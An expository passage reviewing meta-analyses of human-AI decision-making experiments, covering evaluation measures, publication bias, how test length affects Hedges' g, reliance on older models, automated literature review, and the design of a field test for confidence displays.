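Evaluations most often measure performance, but the type of performance matters. Hullman and colleagues found that evaluators tended to measure accuracy, such as how well people read a probability from a chart, rather than the quality of the decisions people made with the chart. Studies also mostly compared uncertainty displays with each other, so the researchers recommend adding a condition that shows no uncertainty.

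They also found that some evaluators compare confidence ratings directly with statistical probabilities, while others treat them as a person's feeling about their own judgement. These interpretations are incompatible, so pooling the ratings would mix two different measures.

Haag's database search gives a rough idea of how often studies of explanations do not measure task performance. Of the 221 articles that reached the full-text stage, he excluded 83 for this reason and another 19 because they had no suitable control group.

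*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveys the tasks, forms of AI assistance and evaluation measures used in more than 100 papers. It concludes that the field needs common frameworks so that studies can build on each other. Until researchers report time, accuracy and confidence in comparable ways, a meta-analysis has to leave out most of the evidence on time, accuracy or confidence.

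### How far to trust the averages

#### Publication bias

If researchers published experiments with 25 people per group only when they found a significant gain, the smallest gain they could publish would be a g of about 0.57, more than six times Haag's average for explanations. Small published experiments would then show larger effects than big ones, a pattern meta-analysts look for with Egger's test.

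In both of their analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias when they compared human-AI combinations with people alone, so AI assistance may help people less than the averages suggest. They found no significant sign of it when they compared the combinations with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In the 2024 paper, they argue that publication bias would favour studies in which the combination succeeds, so it can't explain why combinations did worse on average in that second comparison. Haag found no sign of publication bias in studies of explanations, though his results by risk of bias show that a literature can overstate an effect in other ways.

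#### Mixed tasks and measures

Hedges' g puts seconds, error rates and quality scores on one scale, but it doesn't make them equally valuable. g also depends on the length of the test. Suppose a display raises accuracy by 5 points, and everyone has the same 65% chance of getting each question right without it. With eight questions per person, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 17 points, so g is 0.30. With 50 questions, the standard deviation is 6.7 points and g is 0.74, even though the display raises accuracy by the same amount. Experiments in the 2024 analysis ranged from 15 images to 500, so some of the variation between their effects may come from test length.

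#### Older models and automated reviews

In the 2024 analysis, 107 of the 370 effects involved simple statistical models and 65 involved a simulated AI. About nine in ten of all the effects came from tasks where people chose between options or gave a number, not from writing or programming. The average is therefore a poor guide to how people use today's language models.

*AutoAnalysis* is more current, but it excludes papers that have not passed peer review, which delays new results and leaves out many studies of recent systems. Its automated pipeline can also make mistakes. A second AI agent re-checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but that result is still consistent with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that AI models from different companies may make similar mistakes, and call for larger independent audits.

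### Displays in everyday products

Experiments can't show whether a display still helps people after months of ordinary work. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) warn that the tasks and set-ups researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Researchers may also have had few products to study. Hullman (2019) writes in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* that consumer applications, media articles and data-driven reports rarely presented uncertainty clearly.

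The rules of these meta-analyses would also exclude the most natural field test, in which a company shows the display to a random half of its users and hides it from the rest. Both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues require a measure of people working alone, which this test would lack because everyone would have the AI. Haag accepts comparisons between two groups with AI, but only if one group sees a certain type of explanation, so a confidence score alone would not qualify.

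Such a test could easily include the thousands of people needed to detect a small effect. Usage logs would show how long people took, which answers they changed and how many switched the display off. But the logs would not show whether an accepted answer was right, so the company would need experts to check a random sample of final answers without knowing who had seen the display. If they checked 1,000 answers from each group, each from a different person, and about 90% were right, the test could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about 4 percentage points.
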